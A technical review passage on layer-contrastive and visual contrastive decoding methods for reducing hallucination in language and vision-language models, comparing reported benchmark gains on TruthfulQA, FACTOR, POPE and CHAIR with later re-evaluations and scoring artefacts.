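TruthfulQA's multiple-choice version, which compares the probabilities of listed true and false answers, has three scores, averaged over all questions:

- MC1 gives a point if the best true answer is more probable than every false one.
- MC2 is the true answers' share of the total probability of all listed answers.
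- MC3 is the fraction of the true answers that are more probable than every false one.

Suppose two true answers have probabilities of 0.06 and 0.01, and two false ones have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01. MC1 is then 100%, MC2 is 70% and MC3 is 50%. Only MC1 measures which answer the model would pick.

FACTOR, the second test, presents the model with a passage and four possible continuations, one of which is true. It measures how often the model gives the true one the highest probability. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) reports that FACTOR has 2,994 questions based on Wikipedia, 1,036 based on news and 236 in an "Expert" set.

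Chuang and colleagues tested Meta's first-generation LLaMA models. Each cell shows the percentage score with ordinary decoding, then with DoLa.

| Model | MC1 | MC2 | MC3 | FACTOR, news | FACTOR, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 19.2 → 32.1 | 58.3 → 62.0 | 58.6 → 62.2 |
| LLaMA 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 20.8 → 34.8 | 61.1 → 62.5 | 62.6 → 66.2 |
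| LLaMA 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 24.2 → 34.0 | 63.8 → 65.4 | 69.5 → 70.3 |
| LLaMA 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 22.7 → 34.3 | 63.6 → 66.2 | 72.2 → 72.4 |

MC2 rose by 13 to 23 points, but MC1 barely changed except in the smallest model. FACTOR scores rose by 0.2 to 3.7 points.

The models also wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, and a specially trained version of GPT-3 graded those answers. The next table again subtracts refusals from the truthful answers.

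| Model | True answers, ordinary | True answers, DoLa | False answers, ordinary | False answers, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 27.5% | 41.5% | 69.6% | 57.9% |
| LLaMA 13B | 32.1% | 46.7% | 61.2% | 51.2% |
| LLaMA 33B | 24.4% | 48.2% | 37.5% | 43.6% |
| LLaMA 65B | 31.1% | 49.5% | 49.8% | 45.7% |

These results are better than those of contrastive decoding with a smaller model, which mostly replaced false answers with refusals. With DoLa, every model gave more true answers, and three of the four also gave fewer false ones. LLaMA 33B had often refused to answer, and DoLa replaced many of these refusals with answers, some of them wrong. For example, when asked about the effects of red shoes, it replied "I have no comment" with ordinary decoding, but with DoLa it claimed that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the grader marked as false. In another case, DoLa corrected the date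 the Declaration of Independence was signed from July 4, 1776 to August 2, 1776.

DoLa also used a repetition penalty of 1.2 for its written answers, which may explain part of the drop in refusals. The test's standard prompt contains the phrase "I have no comment", so the penalty would have discouraged refusals by itself if it counted words in the prompt and the ordinary runs didn't use it.

DoLa lowered the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, an early model with about 335 million parameters, from 41.0% to 22.2% on FACTOR's news questions. Guessing would be expected to score 25%. Chuang and colleagues suggest that small models store too few facts for the differences between their layers to be useful.

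### A scoring fault that rewards long answers

The largest gains in the multiple-choice table are partly an artefact of how answers are scored. An answer's score is normally the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which are never positive, so an extra token can't raise the score. DoLa's log-ratios can be positive, as for "Olympia", and each extra token with a positive log-ratio raises the total. A true answer with ten tokens that score 2 each would beat a false answer with five tokens that score 3 each, by 20 to 15.

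Applying softmax to the log-ratios turns them back into probabilities and removes the problem. Chuang and colleagues skipped this step only for multiple-choice TruthfulQA, because the results were better without it. They disclose this in an appendix, where they report an MC2 score for LLaMA 7B of 52.2% with softmax and 63.8% without it. Correct scoring therefore removes half of the reported 23-point gain.

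Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, applied the softmax and tested DoLa on ten models from seven families. For each model, they searched over four ranges of candidate layers, then over six settings of the plausibility constraint, and reported the setting with the highest MC1. Picking the best result should favour DoLa.

The table shows MC2 for eight of the models. The last column is a control with no layer contrast. For this control, the researchers took the final layer's raw scores, shifted them so that none was negative, added 20 to each, and skipped the softmax.

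| Model | Ordinary | DoLa, with softmax | DoLa, without softmax | Ordinary scores plus 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 41% | 52% | 62% | 62% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37% | 53% | 60% | 58% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43% | 44% | 62% | 62% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 49% | 63% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 48% | 63% | 64% |
| OLMo 7B | 40% | 40% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 63% | 46% | 57% | 68% |

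Rewarding length alone improved the scores about as much as the uncorrected version of DoLa did, and more in several models. With correct scoring, only LLaMA 7B and Pythia improved substantially. DoLa seems to help LLaMA 7B, whose MC1 still rose from 26% to 32%, so the method did change which answer ranked first.

Qwen 2 72B's drop in MC2 from 63% to 46% exaggerates the harm, because the DoLa setting was chosen for its MC1. Contrasting with the lowest quarter of the layers gave an MC2 of 60%, still below ordinary decoding. The model's best MC1 with DoLa was also lower than with ordinary decoding, at 39% against 44%. For Qwen 2 7B, the paper gives two different MC2 baselines, one above DoLa's score and one below it, so it is unclear whether DoLa raised or lowered MC2.

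On FACTOR's news questions, LLaMA 7B's accuracy rose from 58% to 63%, which confirms the original result for that model. Pythia's fell from 51% to 48%, and none of the other eight models changed by more than one percentage point.

Da Silva and colleagues couldn't repeat the test of written answers, because OpenAI no longer offered the GPT-3 graders. The scoring fault doesn't affect the original results from that test, since it arises only when a program compares listed answers.

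### Why early layers add little information

Da Silva and colleagues also used the logit lens to track the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers through each model's layers. In most of the models, both stayed low in the early layers and then rose sharply at the same layer. This contradicts the pattern in the Seattle example, where the false answer was probable early and the true one rose late. If both rise together, dividing by an early layer's probabilities does little to distinguish the true answer from the false one.

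Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in confident answers. They recorded the layer from which the first token of the model's eventual answer stayed top-ranked. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, that layer averaged 27.3 of 32 for right answers and 28.4 for wrong ones. In Qwen3-8B, it averaged about 35.3 of 36 for both.

Newer models seem to settle on a prediction at later layers than older ones do. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied early exit, which saves time by stopping at an intermediate layer and using its prediction. The paper compared each layer's raw scores with the final ones in eight models. In Llama 2 7B, the similarity rose early and smoothly, while in Llama 3 8B and the Qwen models it stayed low and then jumped near the end. Even with perfect information about when to stop, Llama 3 8B could skip only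 0.2% of its layers on the MMLU test without losing more than a few points of accuracy, compared with 4.7% for Llama 2 7B. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B was an exception. Its raw scores were close to the final ones from the early layers on, so layer contrast might behave differently in that model.

The early predictions in newer models contain almost no information about the next token. In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of the prediction from the layer that DoLa selected in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Averaged over 1,000 trivia questions, it was 11.75 nats, compared with 1.37 for the final prediction. The highest possible entropy for this model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens is 11.76 nats, so DoLa was subtracting a prediction that gave every token almost the same probability.

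DoLa's selection rule makes this more likely. It picks the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one. The final prediction usually favours a few tokens, so DoLa tends to pick the layer with the flattest distribution. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa often selected the earliest layer available. In Sakai and colleagues' tests of LLaMA 7B on TruthfulQA, it selected layer 16, the lowest candidate, more than 80% of the time.

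A flat early prediction also explains both columns of DoLa results in the table. If each of 128,256 tokens has the same probability, the log-ratio is

log(p ÷ 1/128,256) = log p + 11.76.

Every token gets the same bonus of 11.76. Softmax cancels a constant bonus, so DoLa with the softmax gives the same probabilities as ordinary decoding, apart from the plausibility constraint. Without the softmax, the bonus adds up over the tokens of an answer, which favors longer answers.

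Subtracting a later layer avoids the flat prediction but can greatly reduce accuracy. Huang and colleagues found that DoLa removed 8.3% of one model's confident errors. They also tested 24 versions of layer contrast on 200 confident errors and 200 confident right answers. Among the versions that kept at least 97% of the right answers, the best corrected only four more errors than it caused. In Qwen3-8B, subtracting the raw scores of the second-to-last layer kept 1% of the right answers.

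### Skipping layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues conclude that the amateur should be a damaged version of the whole model. Their method, PruneCD, skips a few layers but still runs the last ones, which sharpen the prediction. To choose which layers to skip, the researchers remove one layer at a time and measure the model's MC1 on a validation set from TruthfulQA. They then skip the layers whose removal lowered the score most. The score for each token is

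log p(full model) − λ × log p(model with skipped layers),

where λ sets the strength of the subtraction. The plausibility constraint still applies.

In a test with eight layers removed, the damaged model's predictions had an average entropy of 2.27 nats. Its top 25 tokens included 15.5 of the full model's top 25 on average, compared with 0.43 for DoLa's early layer. The program runs both versions of the model side by side, which uses more memory but slows generation only slightly, from 35.8 tokens per second with greedy decoding to 33.7. DoLa generated 30.8 tokens per second.

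The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The first two columns are for written answers to TruthfulQA, and the last two give the share of answers that exactly matched the reference. The researchers tuned each method's settings separately on validation questions.

| Method | Truthful | Informative | MC1 | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 88.9% | 42.0% | 38.6% | 67.0% | 37.0% |
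| DoLa | 79.1% | 66.5% | 38.7% | 67.3% | 37.3% |
| PruneCD | 92.8% | 85.2% | 42.8% | 67.5% | 37.6% |

On TruthfulQA, PruneCD clearly did better than greedy decoding. It gave truthful answers 92.8% of the time and informative answers 85.2% of the time, so at least 78% of its answers were both, compared with at most 42% for greedy decoding. The share of false answers fell from 11% with greedy decoding to 7% with PruneCD, but rose to 21% with DoLa.

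Ordinary factual recall improved by only 0.5 points on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions, and by 0.6 to 1.1 points on two smaller Llama models. The layers to skip were chosen for their effect on TruthfulQA, which may explain why scores on that test improved so much more. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, wrote more informative answers with PruneCD, but the share of truthful answers fell from 73.4% to 66.5%.

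PruneCD also raised the 8B model's accuracy on school maths problems from 77.2% to 81.4%. Subtraction helped reasoning more than recall, as it did with a smaller amateur model. PruneCD's reported gains seem to come only from its designers' own experiments so far.

### Following each token across the layers

DoLa picks one layer for all tokens, although different tokens may rise at different depths. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models*, instead follow each candidate token separately. Their method, END, takes the token's probability at each of a range of layers and divides these values by their sum. It then computes the entropy of the result. A token that rises suddenly at the end has low entropy, and one with a steady probability has high entropy. The new score is

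final probability × exp(−λ × cross-layer entropy).

The printed definition of the entropy lacks its minus sign, but the description makes clear that the method favours tokens that rise suddenly.

Suppose "Beijing" has probabilities of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.45 at three layers, and "London", the right answer, has 0.02, 0.08 and 0.40. Their cross-layer entropies are 1.10 and 0.60 nats. With λ = 1, "Beijing" scores 0.15 and "London" scores 0.22, so the answer changes from "Beijing" to "London". As in DoLa, a false token whose probability rises in later layers would get the same advantage.

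Wu and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat. When the model wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA, the share that were true and not refusals rose from 38% to 61%, and the share that were false fell from 42% to 33%. But on Qwen 2 7B Instruct, false answers rose from 26% to 29% as refusals became rarer. In the multiple-choice version, MC1 rose by 0.9 points on Llama 2 7B Chat and by 0.1 to 0.3 points on the larger Llama 2 Chat models.

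END improved factual recall more than PruneCD did. With Llama 2 7B Chat, it raised accuracy from 44.4% to 46.9% on TriviaQA and from 21.8% to 24.0% on Natural Questions, while DoLa gained less than a point on each. On FACTOR, END gained between 0.2 and 1.7 points. DoLa lowered accuracy on all three FACTOR sets, including a drop from 64.8% to 47.9% on the small Expert set.

Yu and colleagues re-tested END on newer models and did not reproduce the recall gains. END raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy by 0.1 points on TriviaQA and lowered it by 0.1 on Natural Questions, and the changes on the two smaller models were similarly small. Yu and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but they tuned END's settings too. END did raise the 8B model's MC1 by 1.4 points, more than in the original study.

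Other methods also use the scores from many layers. *DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) fits a straight line to each token's raw scores across the layers and uses the trend to adjust the token's probability. It reports improvements of up to 4.9% on TruthfulQA and somewhat larger ones on reasoning tests. *Decoding Uncertainty* (2025) describes another method, SLED, which compares the final scores with earlier ones and moves the final scores in small steps towards what the comparison suggests the model knows. A separate paper, *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025), updated SLED's code with help from the original team and obtained results on Llama 2 consistent with the original ones.

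### Choosing the layer by attention

Sakai and colleagues keep DoLa's subtraction but select the earlier layer using the model's attention, which assigns weights to the earlier tokens at each layer. These weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. One rule selects the layer whose distribution diverges most from the last layer's. The others select the layer with the highest entropy, where attention is most spread out, or the lowest, where it is most concentrated.

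They compared these rules with DoLa and ordinary decoding on ten models, using only multiple-choice tests. On LLaMA 7B, the rule that selects the most concentrated attention raised MC2 from DoLa's 56.5% to 62.8% but lowered MC1 from 34.6% to 33.4%. This means the true answers gained probability as a group, but the model would have picked a true answer slightly less often.

On several newer models, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Mistral 7B scored 35.0% to 35.1% on MC1 with DoLa and all three attention rules, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 35.5% to 35.6%. We would expect this if the early layers' predictions are all nearly flat, because subtracting any of them would then have the same effect.

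All four methods still scored about 4 points above ordinary decoding on both models. This conflicts with Da Silva and colleagues' finding that DoLa didn't improve Mistral 7B at all. The most likely explanation is the missing softmax, since Sakai and colleagues say they followed DoLa's evaluation protocol. In Da Silva and colleagues' control, rewarding length alone raised Mistral's MC1 by 4.7 points.

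The FACTOR results are harder to dismiss, because Chuang and colleagues skipped the softmax only on TruthfulQA. In Sakai and colleagues' tests, DoLa raised accuracy on the Wikipedia questions from 60.6% to 64.6% for Mistral 7B and from 63.9% to 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Da Silva and colleagues tested only the news questions, and both studies found almost no change for Mistral on those. DoLa may therefore help some newer models recognise true statements in encyclopedic text. The attention rules added little to DoLa on these questions.

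Layer contrast also made one small model, Gemma 2 2B, much less accurate on FACTOR's news questions. Its accuracy fell from 67.7% to 46.5% with DoLa, and to between 44.0% and 52.7% with the attention rules.

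## Contrastive decoding for questions about images

A vision-language model converts a picture into visual tokens and processes them together with the user's text. When it describes a table, it may follow "a plate with a knife and" with "fork" even if the picture shows no fork. *BTS* (Shin, 2026) uses this example to illustrate object hallucination, the naming of objects that aren't in the image. Researchers often attribute this error to the language model's tendency to continue with probable text.

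Questions about images are a good test of whether steering away from probable text helps. The image shows whether an answer is true, at least for simple objects, so accuracy here means faithfulness to the image. Researchers can also estimate what the model would predict from language patterns alone by running it again with the image damaged or removed. If those patterns cause the errors, subtracting the second prediction from the first should remove them.

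### Damaging the image, the instruction or the visual tokens

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) makes the second prediction from a copy of the image covered in random noise. It uses the usual contrastive formula and plausibility constraint. At the common setting of α = 1, a token's new score is its raw score with the clear image plus the amount by which noise lowers that score.

Suppose a photo shows a knife and a spoon but no fork. With the clear image, "fork" has a raw score of 5 and "spoon" 4.5, so greedy decoding wrongly picks "fork". With the noisy image, "fork" still scores 4.8, because the model has learned to associate forks with knives and spoons, but "spoon" drops to 2. VCD then gives "fork" a score of 5.2 and "spoon" 7, which corrects the error. But if noise lowers both scores by 2.5, VCD gives "fork" 7.5 and "spoon" 7, and the error remains. The method works only if noise lowers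 the true object's score more than the false one's.

Instruction contrastive decoding (ICD) keeps the image clear and adds a misleading instruction, for example by telling the model that it is a confused object detector. Self-introspective decoding (SID) leaves the image and instruction unchanged but, after the early layers, keeps only the visual tokens that receive the least attention.

### Two tests of object hallucination

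POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is present. The absent objects come in three sets: random ones, ones that are common across the image collection, and "adversarial" ones that often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The adversarial set most directly tests the effect of learned associations between objects. However, if a model answers "No" too often, any change that makes it answer "Yes" more often can raise its accuracy, even if the change has nothing to do with the image.

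CHAIR tests captions with a program that compares the objects in each caption with human labels. CHAIR-S is the share of captions that name at least one absent object, and CHAIR-I is the share of all object mentions that are wrong. If one caption mentions four objects, one of them absent, and another correctly mentions six, CHAIR-S is 50% and CHAIR-I is 10%. The test usually uses photos from the COCO collection and counts only 80 types of object.

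A model can improve its CHAIR scores by naming fewer objects. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied four versions of the open vision-language model LLaVA-1.5-7B that had been trained further to reduce hallucination. The original model named 80.5% of the labelled objects that were present, while the four versions named 65.1% to 76.2%. Lee then made the original model end its captions early, so that it named the same share of these objects as each version did. For three of the four versions, early stopping alone reproduced 58% to 86% of the improvement in CHAIR-I.

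### Noise pushes answers towards "Yes"

VCD's reputation rests largely on its POPE scores. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin, Si and Wang (2025) attribute VCD's gains on POPE to two causes unrelated to recognising hallucinations. The first is a general shift towards answering "Yes". The table shows their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B with greedy decoding on two POPE sets, drawn from the image collections COCO and GQA. The right answer is "Yes" for half the questions in each set.

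| Method | COCO random, accuracy | COCO random, "Yes" answers | GQA adversarial, accuracy | GQA adversarial, "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image | 87.1% | 39.2% | 80.9% | 54.0% |
| Noisy image | 76.7% | 28.2% | 71.5% | 41.3% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 46.4% | 78.0% | 63.3% |

Adding noise to the image mostly made the model overlook objects and answer "No", whereas VCD's designers expected it to make the model name absent objects from learned associations. For one photo, the model's count of uncut fruits fell from four to three, two and then none as the noise increased. Subtracting a prediction that leans towards "No" pushes the final answer towards "Yes". This raised accuracy on the COCO set, where the model answered "Yes" too rarely, and lowered it on the GQA set, where it already answered "Yes" too often.

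To check this explanation, Yin and colleagues tried two crude ways of getting more "Yes" answers. The first added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the second changed the answer to "Yes" whenever the two probabilities were close. On the COCO random set, the first method scored 87.6% and the second scored 89.6%, higher than VCD. On the COCO adversarial set, VCD lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 81.9%, while both methods left it almost unchanged.

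### The plausibility constraint on its own

The second cause appears when the model samples its answers. In one example, the model, asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, gave the right answer, "No", a probability of 91.2% and "Yes" 8.8%. Plain sampling gets this wrong 8.8% of the time. The plausibility constraint bars every token less than a tenth as probable as the top one, which here means below 9.12%. This excludes "Yes", so the model always answers correctly, even without the subtraction.

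Yin and colleagues therefore tested the constraint alone. The table shows accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the three GQA sets.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 83.8% | 77.3% | 75.1% |
| Sampling with the constraint alone | 85.4% | 78.6% | 76.3% |
| Sampling with VCD | 86.6% | 78.7% | 76.4% |
| Greedy decoding | 89.4% | 84.0% | 80.9% |

On the two harder sets, the constraint alone produced all but 0.1 points of VCD's gain. Greedy decoding beat VCD by 2.8 to 5.3 points. The paper concludes that the constraint explains nearly all of the gain, but this doesn't hold for some of its other results. On the COCO random set, the constraint accounted for only 1.8 points of VCD's 4.2-point gain. The push towards "Yes" probably explains much of the rest, since the model answered "Yes" too rarely on that set.

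The choice of baseline therefore matters a great deal. Shin notes that the original VCD paper compared the method with sampling and reported that accuracy on adversarial questions rose from 78.96% to 80.88%. In Shin's own tests, greedy decoding reached 83.58% on a slightly different set of questions. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) still makes an uneven comparison, testing its own method with greedy decoding but VCD with nucleus sampling, as in the original paper. Wang and colleagues still describe contrastive decoding as effective against object hallucination in their survey of decoding methods.

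### Whether the subtraction recognises hallucinations

Even if VCD's published gains have other causes, the subtraction might still lower the scores of absent objects more than those of present ones. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. They put 9,000 POPE questions to LLaVA-1.5-7B and examined its "Yes" answers, of which about 3,450 were correct and about 260 were hallucinations.

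For each answer, they measured how far the subtraction moved the raw score of "Yes" relative to "No". A useful subtraction would lower "Yes" for hallucinations and leave it unchanged for correct answers. The table shows how well this shift separates the two groups, measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | AUC | Average shift, hallucinations | Average shift, correct answers | Hallucinations pushed further towards "Yes" |
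|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| ICD | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| SID | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

VCD's result was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, and it made almost every hallucinated "Yes" more likely. ICD shifted hallucinated answers toward "No", but only by 0.17 on average, which rarely changes an answer because the median lead of "Yes" over "No" was 3.16. The test was sensitive enough to detect a real effect, since an artificial shift that Bendre and colleagues built to target absent objects had an AUC of about 0.89.

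The model did have the information needed for a good correction. A probe on its eighth layer predicted whether the object was present with an AUC of 0.958. Bendre and colleagues argue that the damaged run keeps much of this information too, so the subtraction cancels it out. This explanation fits ICD best because its second run receives the whole image.

They dismiss SID's higher AUC because the difference between hallucinations and correct answers explains less than 3% of the variation in its shifts. That figure understates the signal, because only 7% of the "Yes" answers were hallucinations, and such a small group can rarely explain much of the variation. SID raised "Yes" by 1.5 points more for present objects than for absent ones, which is a real difference, though it raised "Yes" for both.

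#### One constant for every question

Bendre and colleagues then replaced the subtraction with a constant, which they added to the score of "Yes" on every question, regardless of the image. The best constant, about 0.84, gave an accuracy of 86.86%, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, 85.89% for SID and 85.04% for both VCD and ICD.

They chose that number using the same 9,000 questions, which slightly inflates its measured accuracy. A second version avoids this by replacing each method's individual shifts with their average. Accuracy rose from 85.04% to 86.48% for VCD and from 85.89% to 86.43% for SID, and fell by 0.11 points for ICD. Even SID, whose shifts carried some information about the image, did better when every question got the same shift.

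### Captions, greedy decoding and random noise

Captions make it easier to separate the effects, because a general push towards "Yes" can't improve a caption. Bendre and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, describe 500 COCO photos. They sampled at temperature 1 except when using greedy decoding. The table shows CHAIR-S, the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object, so lower is better.

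| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Restricting the model to probable tokens, as VCD's constraint does, reduced hallucination in all three models, and adding VCD's subtraction cancelled most or all of the benefit. Greedy decoding, the strictest restriction, had the fewest captions with hallucinations. VCD was meant to work the other way, with the subtraction reducing hallucination by steering the model away from words that are probable from habit, and the constraint only keeping out nonsense.

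With 500 captions, each percentage has a standard error of about 2 points, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. SID's result on LLaVA is the one exception to the pattern, at 51.8% against 53.4% for the constraint alone. This difference may be more than chance, because SID raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered those of 61% of the hallucinated ones among the ten most likely tokens at each step. None of the other eight combinations of model and method clearly did this.

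In a final control, Bendre and colleagues kept the constraint but replaced the subtraction with random numbers of the same average size and spread. On LLaVA, random noise scored 51.4% compared with 57.2% for VCD, and 51.5% compared with 51.8% for SID (lower is better). The constraint, rather than the noise, probably produced the gain here too, because the noise was small and 51.4% is close to the 53.4% for the constraint alone. The comparison does suggest that VCD's subtraction increases hallucination in captions.

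Yin and colleagues found the same using greedy decoding throughout. CHAIR-S was 21.6% without subtraction, 25.4% with VCD and 24.9% with SID. These figures are much lower than those in the table for the same model, so CHAIR scores shouldn't be compared across studies.

Bendre and colleagues tested only three methods, on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their POPE analysis covered only LLaVA-1.5-7B. CHAIR does not count objects outside its 80 types, or errors in colour, number and position.

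### Some contrasts do favour the true object

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, argue that POPE and CHAIR measure too many things at once to show whether a subtraction works. In their test, they show the model one of 2,000 COCO photos and ask which of five objects is visible. One is present, and the other four include objects that often appear with the photo's contents and one that almost never does. Because the model has to choose between the objects, a shift that affects all five equally doesn't change its answer.

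For a true object and a false one, they calculate

margin = (clear − damaged score of the true object) − (clear − damaged score of the false object).

A positive margin means the subtraction helps the true object. In the first cutlery example, the margin is (4.5 − 2) − (5 − 4.8) = 2.3. In the second, where noise lowered both scores equally, it is zero. The researchers calculate the margins before applying any plausibility constraint, then average them over the false objects.

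They tested VCD, ICD, SID and a fourth method, AvisC. In its second run, AvisC keeps only the visual tokens that receive unusually high attention and blanks out the rest. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Method | Average margin | Questions with a positive margin | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | – | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | −0.03 | 41.6% | 69.2% | 63.3% |
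| ICD | 0.39 | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 1.28 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 3.25 | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

VCD also fails here. It corrected 62 wrong answers but spoiled 100 right ones, and it lowered accuracy on all four models in the study. AvisC corrected 255 and spoiled only 15. SID corrected the most, 288, but spoiled 81, which helps explain why a stronger subtraction made it worse. ICD's margins on this model were small but consistent, and a stronger subtraction increased them. On another model, InstructBLIP 13B, ICD's average margin was negative and accuracy fell from 21.8% to 12.8%.

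The results for SID conflict with Bendre and colleagues' less than they first seem to. On POPE, SID raised "Yes" by 1.5 points more for present objects than for absent ones, and its average margin on CONCOR is a similar 1.28. The two tests measure different things, but both suggest that SID contains some information about the image. This information is hard to see on POPE because SID also pushes answers towards "Yes" in general, but it shows when the choice is between objects.

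However, CONCOR's accuracy figures come from sampling at temperature 1, with no comparison to greedy decoding. If the true object is already the most probable option and the subtraction widens its lead, sampling picks it more often, as greedy decoding always would. Some of the gain might therefore disappear against a greedy baseline.

Methods that were better at choosing between objects also didn't reliably reduce hallucinations in captions. On AMBER, another caption test, 46.4% of ordinary captions contained a hallucination, compared with 39.0% for SID and 48.0% for AvisC, the method with the best margins. Chen and colleagues suggest that AvisC changes the rest of the caption in ways that make later errors more likely. When they had the ordinary model continue text that AvisC had started, the hallucination rate was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when it continued its own text.

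### Methods compared with greedy decoding

Shin removed the image completely for the second prediction and compared the results with those of greedy decoding on the same questions. The table shows POPE accuracy for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,400 questions per set.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 88.17% | 86.29% | 83.58% |
| Subtracting the noisy-image prediction | 87.50% | 84.54% | 80.71% |
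| Subtracting the no-image prediction | 88.42% | 86.92% | 84.50% |

Subtracting the no-image prediction beat greedy decoding on all three sets, but only the gain on the adversarial set was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Shin tuned the strength of this subtraction on separate questions but did not tune the noisy-image version, so the comparison is uneven.

The gain on adversarial questions is small but seems real. Wrong "Yes" answers fell from 141 to 125, and wrong "No" answers fell from 253 to 247. Adding a constant to "Yes" cannot reduce both kinds of error, so it could not have produced this result. The same holds for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA on these questions. On a newer model, LLaVA-NeXT, all 69 changed answers went from "No" to "Yes", and wrong "Yes" answers increased. Shin accepts that a general shift could explain the gain on that model.

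Shin also found that the change in an answer's log-probability when the image was removed predicted errors well. Among "Yes" answers, it separated wrong from right with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.91, far above the 0.523 for VCD's noise. But the change may mostly reflect how confident the model was with the image. Without the image, the model has only the object's name to go on, so its prediction may vary little between questions.

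Subtracting the no-image prediction made captions less accurate. CHAIR-I rose from 25.7% to 28.2%, even though captions became 16% shorter. Many words are plausible at each step of a caption, so the subtraction has more chances to replace a good word than in a one-word answer.

Some hallucinations may not come from habits learned from text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Where It Matters*, took 136 POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B had wrongly answered "Yes". In each picture, they covered an object that was present and that the model had attended to. This corrected 23.5% of the errors, while covering an equally large area elsewhere corrected 2.2%. In the cases corrected by covering the object, the model seems to have mistaken that object for the one in the question. Subtracting the model's predictions without the image can't be relied on to fix this. Their method finds the relevant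 part of the image, hides it in the second run, and directs attention to that place in both runs.

Other recent methods change how the model processes the image instead of subtracting a prediction. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts*, suppress parts of the attention mechanism that spread their attention thinly over the image and focus on the system instructions. They then add the resulting prediction to the ordinary one, which favours words that are likely under both, and report a 22.9% improvement on CHAIR. *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) adjusts the model's internal activations and lowers LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-I from 7.08% with greedy decoding to 4.92%. The captions' overlap with reference texts stayed about the same, but overlap doesn't measure how many of the objects in the picture a caption names. Because stopping captions early can improve CHAIR scores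 by itself, a comparison at equal coverage is needed to determine whether the model identifies objects more accurately or just names fewer of them.

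## Prompts that ask for less generic or more varied answers

Users who can't see a model's scores can still prompt it for an unusual answer, several different answers or more detail. Variety reduces accuracy only slightly when a question has many right answers, but when only one answer is right, at least four of any five different answers must be wrong.

### How a prompt differs from a decoding rule

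Changing the prompt, unlike changing the decoding rule, makes the model compute new probabilities, so an improbable answer can become the most probable. Suppose a model asked to name a fruit gives "apple" a probability of 0.6 and "rambutan" 0.001. Changing the temperature would still leave "apple" more probable than "rambutan". But if the prompt asked for an unusual fruit, the model might give "rambutan" the highest probability, 0.4, and "apple" almost nothing, so even greedy decoding would choose "rambutan".

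A prompt that asks for a less generic answer makes unusual answers more likely without affecting whether they are correct. A model asked to name a fruit can say "rambutan" instead of "apple" and still be right. But on questions with only one right answer, if the obvious answer is right 90% of the time, a model that follows an instruction to avoid it can be right at most 10% of the time.

Models don't always follow such instructions, and the form of the request affects whether they do. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for plausible but wrong solutions to 50 school maths problems, to use as training material. Only 34% of the solutions were wrong when they were requested one at a time, compared with 74% when five were requested together with a probability for each. Asking for alternatives made it easier for the model to give something other than its usual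 answer, which here was the correct one.

### The preference for familiar text

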